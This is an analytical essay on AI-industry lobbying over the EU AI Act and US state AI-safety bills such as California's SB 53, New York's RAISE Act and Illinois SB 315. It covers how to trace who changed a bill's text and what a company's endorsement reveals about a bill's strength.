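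Whether the AI Office uses its powers is partly a political decision, and governments are again bargaining over it alongside companies. Bertuzzi reported that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. A company facing an EU fine may therefore have the US government arguing on its side, possibly by threatening tariffs, which no lobbyist could do. European companies have their own access to the Commission. The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* reports that von der Leyen appointed Siemens chairman Jim Hagemann Snabe as the EU's envoy for industrial AI. Centre-left legislators and watchdog groups objected that the Commission was too close to the companies it regulates. The Commission answered that the post was unpaid and that it saw no conflict of interest.

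American governors also worry about losing AI companies, but Newsom and Hochul each had to consider only one state's law, and neither was trying to help a local company catch up with leading foreign companies. In the EU, a government can adopt a company's request as national policy and bring it to the Council, where the government has a vote. The request then becomes France's or Germany's position in the negotiations, and the company may never have to defend it in public.

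## How outsiders find out who changed a bill

TIME used a freedom of information request to get the paper in which OpenAI told European officials what it wanted from the AI Act. When the San Francisco Public Press asked for records on SB 53, California's Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and advocacy groups had sent to committees, but no communications between companies and the bill's author. Evidence like this shows what companies wanted and what legislators did, but not whether one caused the other.

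When a legislator makes a change that a company wanted, the reason may be that the governor asked for it or that the clause was badly drafted. Companies can also influence a bill without leaving a trace in any amendment, if legislators expect so much opposition to a clause that they never write it.

### Comparing versions of a bill

California publishes each version of a bill with its date, so anyone can find out when a clause changed, often to within a few days. The Legislature doesn't publish who asked for the change.

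The most important edits can be as small as one word. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has helped California legislators draft AI rules, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that industry lobbyists ask for "shall" to be changed to "may". This makes a duty optional, and a reader looking for deleted paragraphs would miss it.

Readers can also easily compare the wrong versions of a bill. In July 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the audits in New York's RAISE Act as a reason to add audits to SB 53. But they linked to an earlier version of the RAISE Act, and New York's legislators had removed the audits before passing the bill.

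### Matching letters to amendments

In July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked Wiener to exclude six things from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: blackmail, theft by deception, federal operations, publicly available data, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and cyber threats. The September text excluded federal operations, public information and non-material contributions.

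The trade associations seem to have gotten half of what they wanted, though Wiener may have copied the last two exclusions from his earlier bill, SB 1047, which contained close versions of them. In 2024, Anthropic had asked for something like the federal exclusion.

The clause on contractors better illustrates the risk of crediting a change to the first letter that seems to match it. The associations objected to calling contractors "employees" in the whistleblower rules, but they suggested a new term, "covered person", that would have protected both groups. Wiener dropped contractors altogether. His change more closely matches a 2024 letter in which Anthropic asked the Assembly Appropriations Committee to remove every whistleblower requirement that mentioned contractors. But that letter was about a different bill, and nothing public shows that Anthropic repeated the request.

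A group's actions after an amendment can also help show who changed a bill. In *Chamber Efforts Yield Success on Cost Drivers* (2026), CalChamber took credit for changes to AB 1979, a bill that would have banned AI tools in health care. A lobbying group has a reason to tell its members that it wins, but CalChamber also dropped its opposition once the bill changed, as one would expect if the two sides had made a deal.

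### Who removed the audits from SB 53?

The audit clause is a good test of these methods because it lasted only six weeks, and several groups wrote letters during that time.

- 12 July 2025: The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and their allies sent Wiener a long list of objections. The list did not include audits, because the bill did not yet require any.
- 16 July: The privacy committee added the audits. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that it advanced the bill despite renewed objections from the industry.
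- 7 August: Encode (2025) and the other sponsors wrote in support of the bill, including its audits.
- 11 August: Lehane (2025) asked Newsom, on OpenAI's behalf, to accept other safety frameworks in place of California's rules. This could have spared OpenAI the audits without anyone deleting them.
- 12 August: The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, told Newsom that adding audits had moved the bill "in the wrong direction". It asked him to veto the bill if it reached him in that form.
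- 20 August: The audits were still in the bill when the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) published its analysis.
- 21 August: The Business Software Alliance (2025) told the chair of that committee, Buffy Wicks, that audits were premature. It argued that auditors had no agreed standards and would need access to trade secrets.
- 29 August: The bill came out of Wicks's committee without the audits.

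Two associations objected to the clause in writing in the 17 days before it was removed. Neither was on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of opponents in July, but both were on it in September. The committee's staff attributed the bill's narrowing to "opposition concerns" and listed the removal of the audits first among the changes.

Cost is the most obvious innocent explanation, but a weak one here, even though the Appropriations Committee's job is to consider what bills cost the state. Developers would have paid for the audits themselves, starting in 2030. The committee's staff expected the Department of Justice to need about $2 million a year to run and enforce the whole bill, and gave no separate figure for audits. The audits would have cost the state something, because the department would have had to summarise auditors' reports and could have sued bad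 auditors. But the committee kept the provision for planning a public computing cluster, and officials expected that planning to cost $2.5 million if the Legislature funded it.

Legislators therefore probably removed the audits to reduce opposition, but it is much harder to tell whose opposition mattered. One association had written to the governor and the other to the committee chair, while TechNet had talked to Wiener. The same month, a coalition including TechNet (2025) called the auditor requirements in another bill, AB 1018, "onerous, unworkable, unnecessary, and unjustified". Any of these groups might have prompted the removal, or Newsom's office might have wanted the audits gone before it read any letters.

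The letters are weaker evidence than their dates suggest, because trade associations often object to audits. In its letter, the Consumer Technology Association also objected to audits in a health care bill, in SB 1047 and, mistakenly, in the RAISE Act. An association that objects to nearly every audit clause will also have objected to the ones that legislators remove for other reasons. The Business Software Alliance also complained about the 15-day deadline for incident reports, which legislators kept.

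No one can attribute the deletion to a particular developer either. OpenAI was one of the Business Software Alliance's 40 members, but so were Zoom and Docusign, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI asked for the passage on audits. Anthropic's 2024 letter did not mention audits.

### Why California's correspondence stays closed

The missing evidence, if it exists, is probably in messages to Wiener, his staff or the governor. California's Legislature has its own records law, the Legislative Open Records Act, which exempts the correspondence of legislators and their staff, but letters in a committee's file on a bill are generally open. The Business Software Alliance's six-page letter to Wicks is therefore easy to find, but outsiders might never have seen it if the association had emailed it to one of Wiener's aides instead.

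Transformer reported that companies raised most of their objections to SB 53 with Wiener's office, and the exemption hides what they said there. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Wiener also wrote to several AI companies in the summer of 2025 to ask for suggestions, and the exemption would cover their replies.

The exemption allows legislators to withhold correspondence but doesn't require them to. Wiener could have released his, but the San Francisco Public Press reported that he did not respond to its request. The state's Public Records Act has a similar exemption for the governor's correspondence, but Lehane's letter to Newsom is public because OpenAI posted it on its website.

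Legislators have good reason to keep some of these messages private, because people write to them about illnesses, debts and immigration cases. But a narrower exemption could protect those messages while making public any message in which a registered lobbyist proposes wording for a pending bill.

### What a 95% match measures

When legislators copy text, outsiders can trace its source without seeing anyone's correspondence. The San Francisco Public Press found that the industry-friendly provisions copied into New York's RAISE Act matched California's text by about 95%, but it didn't explain how it calculated the figure.

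The 95% figure covers only the provisions identified as copied, not all 455 lines of the New York amendment, so it doesn't mean that 95% of New York's law came from California. It is also partly circular, because passages picked out as copied will naturally match their source.

Two versions of a clause can share most of their words and still differ greatly in meaning. SB 53's July clause on stolen model weights had 15 words. Wiener changed one of them and added seven, so that companies had to report a theft only if it resulted in death or injury. The September clause kept 14 of the original 15 words, a match of 93%, but it no longer gave the state an early warning. Those 14 words were only 64% of the new clause's 22 words. A match percentage means little unless the person who calculated it says which version's word count they divided by.

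Overlap also doesn't show who wanted the text copied. For New York, the best evidence of that came from an interview in which Gounardes said Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach.

### Leaks, filings and interviews

A leak can reveal the exact wording a company proposed, as it did when Politico published Anthropic's federal draft. But a leaked draft doesn't show whether any legislator used it, and the leaker chooses what to leave out. Amodei says an earlier, stronger Anthropic draft was one of the sources for SB 53. If Anthropic published that draft, outsiders could quickly check his claim by comparing it with the bill.

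Lobbying filings show who paid to influence a bill, but not what they asked for. They are most useful for deciding whom to interview.

Interviews come closest to explaining why a clause changed, but their reliability depends on the speaker's memory and motives. Sunny Gandhi, whose group co-sponsored SB 53, said that companies had pressed Wiener's team about whistleblowers. His account is fairly strong evidence because a sponsor gains little from admitting that companies influenced the bill. Memory can fail quickly, though. When the San Francisco Public Press interviewed Wiener five days after the Assembly's vote, he couldn't recall many details.

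### What larger studies have found

Studies of many rules or bills can look for patterns that no single case would reveal. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared the requests in almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 US federal rules with the changes agencies made between the draft and final versions. Agencies tended to make changes that businesses asked for, but did not appear to do the same for other groups. This research was possible because federal agencies must publish their draft rules and usually publish the comments too. Legislators make many of their changes after private conversations, so the same method would miss much of the lobbying on a bill like SB 53.

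*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, follows 98 issues in Washington and draws on interviews with more than 300 people involved. The side with more resources had only a small advantage, and nothing had changed on about 60% of the issues after four years. These findings don't show that lobbying is harmless, because a company that opposes new rules wins when nothing changes, and it may have built up its advantage long before the researchers arrived.

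Copying is common in state legislatures. *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, used software to compare nearly a million bills with model bills written by interest groups. It found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models over eight years, more than 2,100 of which became law. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, found that legislators with less staff and experience relied more on models from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a business-backed group. That is a reason to watch for copied AI bills in states with part-time legislatures. However, comparing texts requires a known original, and AI companies' suggested amendments are mostly private.

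There is less research on AI lobbying itself. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. These counts don't measure how often each kind of influence changed a law, and 17 people can't represent everyone who works on AI policy.

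AIAL's newer study counts instances of capture in articles about AI policy, so it depends on what journalists noticed. Both studies are more useful for deciding where to look for influence than for estimating how much there is.

### Clauses that nobody writes

If the experts were right to put agenda-setting first, comparing versions of a bill will miss some of the most important influence. SB 1047, which was vetoed after months of opposition from the industry, would have banned releasing unreasonably risky models. Wiener left that ban out of every version of SB 53, so a list of SB 53's amendments would omit what may have been the industry's largest gain.

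The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that powerful groups can keep an issue from coming up for a decision at all. One way to look for such influence is to compare similar places, as Matthew Crenson did in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) with two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a clean air law in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated, didn't pass one until 1962, although the company had done little open lobbying. Crenson concluded that U.S. Steel's reputation for power had been enough to delay the law.

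A similar comparison for AI could check whether states where the developers are based write weaker bills. California, home to most of the large American developers, dropped its audit requirement, while Illinois, home to none of them, enacted a similar one. This fits Crenson's argument. But Illinois acted ten months later, after AI had advanced and OpenAI and Anthropic had come to support audits there, so the timing could explain the difference just as well.

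## What a company's endorsement says about a bill's strength

Companies endorse bills publicly, but outsiders may never learn who asked for a change to the text. Legislators, journalists and voters therefore use endorsements as a shortcut for judging a bill, though they disagree about what an endorsement is evidence of.

The disagreement is partly about what "strong" means. A bill can be much weaker than its first draft and still much better than no law. For anyone worried about catastrophes, a bill should probably count as strong if it makes frontier developers do substantially more to prevent severe harm than they otherwise would.

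### Dilution, workable strength or neither

People who think an endorsement shows that a bill has been diluted argue that a company can estimate the bill's cost to itself better than any outsider, and will tend to endorse bills that cost it little. The duties that cost it least are the ones it already performs, so a law made up of those changes little. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed as a way to "formalize" existing practices, fits this account well. KQED made a similar judgement in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

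A duty can be easy for a company to meet and still be valuable to the public, which weakens this argument. Telling the state about stolen model weights takes a few hours of staff time and might help the police stop an attack. Writing an existing practice into law also stops companies from dropping it later.

The opposite view is that an endorsement shows a bill is both strong and workable. Developers know which duties their staff can carry out, and a company that has publicly backed yearly audits cannot easily tell the next legislature that audits are impossible. American workers' compensation laws are a good precedent. In the early twentieth century, employers faced expensive and unpredictable lawsuits from injured workers. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, cite a 1910 survey of 25,000 employers in which 95% favoured automatic compensation for accidents. States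 then quickly passed compensation laws. Workers benefited from these laws that business wanted, although Hacker and Pierson add that none of them threatened local companies' profits.

A third group thinks people can learn very little from an endorsement without reading the bill. A company takes one position on a bill with dozens of clauses, some of which it may dislike. Summaries of the bill can also be wrong. Springfield Business Journal reported that New York's law requires a single independent audit. The law does not, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wrote that New York had removed its audit requirement.

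Reading the bill works for people who have the time, but a legislator with two aides and hundreds of bills needs shortcuts. A shortcut that is right most of the time would be useful, so it matters how much an endorsement should change the mind of someone who hasn't read the bill.

### How much an endorsement should change a reader's mind

Imagine 200 AI bills, 100 strong and 100 weak. Before hearing from any company, a reader should give each bill a 50% chance of being strong. The table shows the chance the reader should give a bill after learning the position of one of two imaginary companies.

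| | Strong bills it endorses | Weak bills it endorses | Chance that a bill it endorses is strong | Chance that a bill it doesn't endorse is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that leans towards weak bills | 30% | 60% | 33% | 64% |
| Company that leans towards strong bills | 50% | 25% | 67% | 40% |

The first company endorses 90 bills, of which 30 are strong. The second endorses 75, of which 50 are strong. The same public endorsement should therefore make the reader more pessimistic about a bill's strength if it comes from the first company, and more optimistic if it comes from the second.

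Only the ratio between a company's endorsement rates for strong and weak bills matters. If a company endorsed 2% of strong bills and 4% of weak ones, a bill it endorsed would still have a 33% chance of being strong, so a company doesn't become a better guide by endorsing rarely. If two companies both had the second record and decided independently, a bill they both endorsed would have an 80% chance of being strong. The actual chance is lower because companies read the same text and often talk to each other.

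These figures are invented. To get real ones, researchers would have to list every serious AI bill, including those that failed and those that companies ignored. People who didn't know the companies' positions would then score each version for strength before anyone counted the endorsements.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) scores AI policy documents on several subjects. On safety and security, it gives New York's RAISE Act about 53, the EU AI Act 58, and an international standard for managing AI systems 62. Companies can ignore that standard without paying a fine, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a document would force developers to change. To measure that, researchers would also need to account for enforcement.

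Frontier developers have taken clear public positions on too few strong bills to show how often they endorse them. Even if a company had endorsed three out of ten strong bills, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and no frontier developer has yet taken a clear public position on anything close to ten. Anyone who is confident about what a company's endorsement shows is relying mostly on a theory of what the company wants.

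### When a biased adviser is the most useful one

In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert argued that an adviser with a known bias can be more useful than a neutral one. Boudreau (2016) explains the reasoning in *The Persuasion Effects of Political Endorsements*. Advice is worth getting only if it might change a decision, and a neutral adviser's opinion is often too weak to do that. When a biased adviser recommends the option it was expected to oppose, the recommendation can prevent a large mistake.

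Suppose a legislator thinks an AI bill has a 30% chance of being workable, and will vote for it only if that chance rises above 50%. The legislator can ask one of three advisers. A neutral expert judges bills correctly 65% of the time. A trade association supports 10% of workable bills and 2% of unworkable ones. A developer that likes regulation supports 90% of workable bills and 60% of unworkable ones.

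| Adviser | Chance that the bill is workable if the adviser supports it | If the adviser opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 44% | 19% |
| Trade association | 68% | 28% |
| Developer that likes regulation | 39% | 10% |

Only the trade association can change this legislator's vote, and only by supporting the bill. Its opposition hardly matters, because it opposes almost everything.

A legislator who starts at 70% and plans to vote yes should listen to the developer that likes regulation rather than the association. If that developer opposed the bill, the chance would fall to 37% and the legislator should vote no. The association's opposition would lower it only to 68%. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) similarly argues that in foreign policy, an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn leaders of a danger that a neutral adviser would not raise.

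By this reasoning, Jack Clark's criticism of the original RAISE Act should have worried the bill's supporters more than the Chamber of Progress's criticism, because his company, Anthropic, usually favours AI laws. OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois was also more informative than Anthropic's, because a year earlier OpenAI had asked California to accept looser alternatives to the state's rules.

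But OpenAI's support is evidence that the Illinois audits are *workable*, and a bill can be workable because it asks for very little. Companies are biased against heavy burdens, so an endorsement is more credible as evidence that a bill isn't too strict than as evidence that it is strong enough. A legislator who worries that a bill is too weak should give more weight to a company's complaint that it does too little, because that complaint goes against the company's bias. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made this complaint about SB 53, but OpenAI's is weaker evidence because it came too late for anybody to act on it.

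Calvert's argument also requires the legislator to know which way the adviser is biased. The Chamber of Progress's bias is easy to identify, but Anthropic's is much harder because its motives are in dispute. If Anthropic mainly wants rules that restrain a dangerous AI race, its support for a strict bill is unsurprising but sincere. If it mainly wants to burden its competitors, the same support is evidence that the bill would hurt them.

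An adviser may also mislead people. Boudreau describes a 1998 model by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, in which listeners believe an adviser only if they think it probably knows the facts and probably shares their interests. In the model, an adviser with opposing interests will still tell the truth if listeners are likely to check and the penalty for lying is large. Anyone can check Anthropic's claim that SB 53 matched existing practice, because developers publish their safety frameworks. But outsiders can't easily check a company's claim that a bill is as strict as the company can tolerate, and companies usually face no penalty for exaggerating.

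### Endorsing the lesser evil

Voters sometimes do well by opposing whatever an industry supports. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated proposals about car insurance, and Lupia surveyed voters as they left the polls. According to Boudreau, poorly informed voters who knew which proposals came from the insurance industry voted much like well-informed ones. They did so even though the industry had given its proposals friendly titles such as "No Fault Automobile Insurance".

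That worked because drivers wanted cheaper insurance and insurers didn't. AI developers and the public have fewer disagreements, since a catastrophe would be bad for both. *Efficient use of reference group cues in a single dimension* (Grofman and Norrander, 1990) identifies another condition, which is that the group endorses only proposals close to its own ideal. People who want something very different should then vote against whatever it endorses. If the group also endorses proposals it merely considers the lesser of two evils, its endorsement is of limited value to them.

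Suppose bills are rated for strictness from 0, meaning no law, to 10, the strictest bill anyone has proposed, and a company's ideal law is a 3. If the alternative is no law, the company prefers any bill between 0 and 6, because such a bill is closer to 3 than 0 is. If it expects legislators to pass a law at 9 otherwise, it prefers any bill below 9, including one at 8 that it would have opposed when the alternative was no law. Its ideal law is the same in both cases, but it could endorse a bill at 4 or one at 8.

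It can be hard to tell whether a company that endorses a bill has a "genuine preference" for it or is showing "reluctant acquiescence." Hacker and Pierson call this the problem of preferences. They think the final choice between two bills often matters less than how those two became the only options. If both bills are weak, the company has probably already won, even if the stronger one passes.

The history of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, shows that business groups may support a law they would rather not have. Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, found that in 1960 doctors and business groups backed a modest aid programme for poor elderly people, hoping to head off a larger one. After the 1964 election made a larger programme almost certain, an official of the National Association of Manufacturers wrote that industry could strongly support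 a major part of the eventual law. Broockman's archival evidence shows that the association would have preferred no such programme, though a historian who found only that letter might conclude that business wanted Medicare.

Not everyone accepts this view of business. Chapin (2019) praises the political scientist Peter Swenson for finding significant business support for federal health programmes. If Swenson is right, some companies meant what they said. Both sides of this argument can use Broockman's remedy, which is to compare what a group says at different times and to different audiences. If a group voices support only when a stricter law looks likely, it is probably trying to avoid that law.

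Even support for a larger law can be an attempt to prevent one that goes further. According to Broockman, Representative Wilbur Mills roughly tripled the scope of Medicare, partly to reduce later demand for insurance that covered everyone. OpenAI may have a similar purpose in campaigning for state audit laws while warning against going further.

### Why opposition is a poor measure too

Opposition to a strict draft is no evidence that the final law is strict, though people who distrust endorsements are sometimes tempted to treat it that way. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act said their law "came despite ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists", as the San Francisco Public Press reported. Most of that opposition was aimed at the June text, which Hochul had already insisted on replacing.

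A company may also oppose a bill that it would accept. For example, a legislator might propose a bill at 5 when the company prefers any bill below 6 to having no law. If the company admits that 5 is acceptable, the bill will probably stay at 5. If it calls the bill unworkable, the nervous legislator may cut it to 4. The company has to write a letter and lose some goodwill to object, and an observer who sees the letter may conclude that 5 was a radical proposal. Broockman lists this tactic among the main ways that political groups misrepresent their views, and quotes Swenson's comparison with a customer who acts unenthusiastic so that a car salesman will lower the price.

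Some groups object to bills so regularly that their opposition isn't evidence of whether a bill is strict or mild. The Chamber of Progress opposed some version of each of SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. Yet the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the audit in the Illinois bill "relatively modest" and notes that some published frameworks contain promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could find that a company had broken. An association's position may not reflect its members' views either, since Swenson found that trade associations often opposed reform without strong support from their members.

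How hard a company fights a bill is more informative than whether it endorses it. A company that spends money and calls in political favours to fight a bill probably cares more about the outcome than one that lets a trade association send a letter. OpenAI and Meta fought SB 1047 much harder than SB 53. But fierce opposition doesn't show whether a bill is strong or badly designed, because companies have good reason to fight both.

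### Four tests for a reader

A reader who has an endorsement and a few hours can learn much more by making four comparisons:

- Earlier drafts show which duties disappeared before the company endorsed the bill, and which ones legislators added.
- Companies' published safety frameworks show whether the bill requires anything they don't already do.
- Rivals' positions show which clauses other developers find expensive, provided that the reader discounts groups that oppose everything.
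- The endorser's later behaviour shows whether it treats the law as a starting point or as a limit.

The table applies these tests to the final text of SB 1047 and to the three state laws. Illinois legislators built their bill on the other two states' laws, so those are the most useful earlier versions to compare it with.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
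| Company support | Anthropic: benefits "likely" exceed costs | Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it after Hochul signed | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed |
| Earlier drafts | Fewer fines before harm; earlier audits | Lost audits and most early warning | Lost the ban on unsafe releases and most of the maximum fine | Adds yearly audits to the other states' rules |
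| Existing practice | Went well beyond it | Mostly matched it at the leading companies | Added little for companies already under SB 53 | Added an outside check on existing promises |
| Rivals | OpenAI, Google and Meta criticised it | No other large developer openly endorsed it | OpenAI liked its similarity to SB 53 | Trade associations opposed the audits |
| Endorser's later behaviour | Amodei called his letter cautiously supportive | Anthropic sought more, then circulated a federal override | OpenAI urged other states to align their laws | OpenAI used it against a stricter bill; Anthropic backed that bill |
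| Best reading | Strong bill, lukewarm support | Diluted, but better than no law | Support is weak evidence of strength | Modest but real progress |

SB 1047 was probably the strictest of the four and got the most hesitant support, which fits the dilution argument. For example, it required developers to be able to shut down their models, while the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 only required them to disclose whether they could. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* said SB 53 was more likely to become law partly because it contained only transparency rules.

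Illinois breaks the pattern because its law is stricter than California's, yet two large developers endorsed it instead of one. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that both companies endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it, when their opposition could still have mattered. This is the best evidence among the four that companies will accept new duties. But some of the law also suited them. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it added stronger whistleblower duties but also stopped local governments from regulating AI. Growing public alarm about AI may also have influenced the companies.

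The companies' support for New York's law was the least informative. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law in December 2025, after Hochul had signed it. The sponsors had not yet introduced the rewritten text, so the public could not compare the companies' statements with the wording. Hacker and Pierson warn that companies often accept a law once they have little chance of removing it, so support at that stage is poor evidence of what they wanted beforehand.

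The endorser's later behaviour mattered most for the Illinois bill and SB 53. In May 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois bill looked much the same. Only their later disagreement over the Massachusetts evaluations showed that Anthropic was willing to go further.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed", but the federal draft it circulated a year later did not give them that ability. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, who said a law that overrides the states should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". The draft would have surprised a reader who took the 2025 endorsement as a promise to seek flexible rules.

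### How an endorsement changes a bill's chances

An endorsement can also change what happens to a bill. *Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, 2019) studied the letters that members of Congress send to colleagues to win support for their bills. Endorsements from well-connected groups attracted more cosponsors, particularly early on, when members knew little about a bill. Most legislators know little about frontier AI, so a developer's endorsement may influence them more than an endorsement on a familiar subject would.

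An endorsement also gives undecided legislators political cover. If an opponent says a bill will drive AI companies out of the state, a legislator can answer that one of those companies supports it. The Daily Herald reports that the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously and that only five senators voted against it. Cover may have helped, but the endorsements probably weren't essential to such a large majority. In California, Newsom probably needed cover most, since legislators had shown little objection even to the stricter July version of SB 53.

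Companies have bargaining power because their endorsement gives a bill's author political cover. Grossman and Helpman, in *Competing for Endorsements*, model politicians who compete for the backing of interest groups, and find that the resulting policies may favour those groups at the public's expense. Something similar can happen with a single bill if its author gives up clauses to win an endorsement. A company can ask for more when it is the only one willing to endorse, because an author with two willing companies, as in Illinois, can refuse one's demands and still have the other's support.

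A bill's author can also reward an endorsement with praise. After Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener called it "a courageous and steadfast champion for innovating safely and responsibly" in a statement quoted by KQED. Such praise is valuable to a company that hopes to be known for safety, even if the bill places almost no burden on it.

When an AI company endorses a compromise bill, advocates for a stronger one find it awkward to object, because the compromise's supporters can ask why they would block a bill that even an AI company accepts. But if the advocates stay quiet, observers may assume they are satisfied with the bill, as may have happened to the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy after the last cuts to SB 53.

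A bill's sponsors have even more reason to praise a compromise, because they need to show results. The San Francisco Public Press found that when Hochul signed the RAISE Act, its sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, issued a press release about its "nation-leading protections" that did not mention their agreement to rewrite it. A month later Gounardes was more candid, saying "I am happy where we ended" but that he didn't want the conversation to end there. Sponsors' praise for a bill therefore calls for almost as much caution as companies' praise.

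Advocates seem to feel more pressure to accept a weak bill when they have no better alternative. In September 2025, the likely alternative to the weakened SB 53 was another year without a state law, and the bill's three sponsoring groups kept supporting it. In October 2026, advocates could compare Anthropic's federal draft with the stricter FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House. They attacked the draft within days, and Anthropic agreed to revise it.
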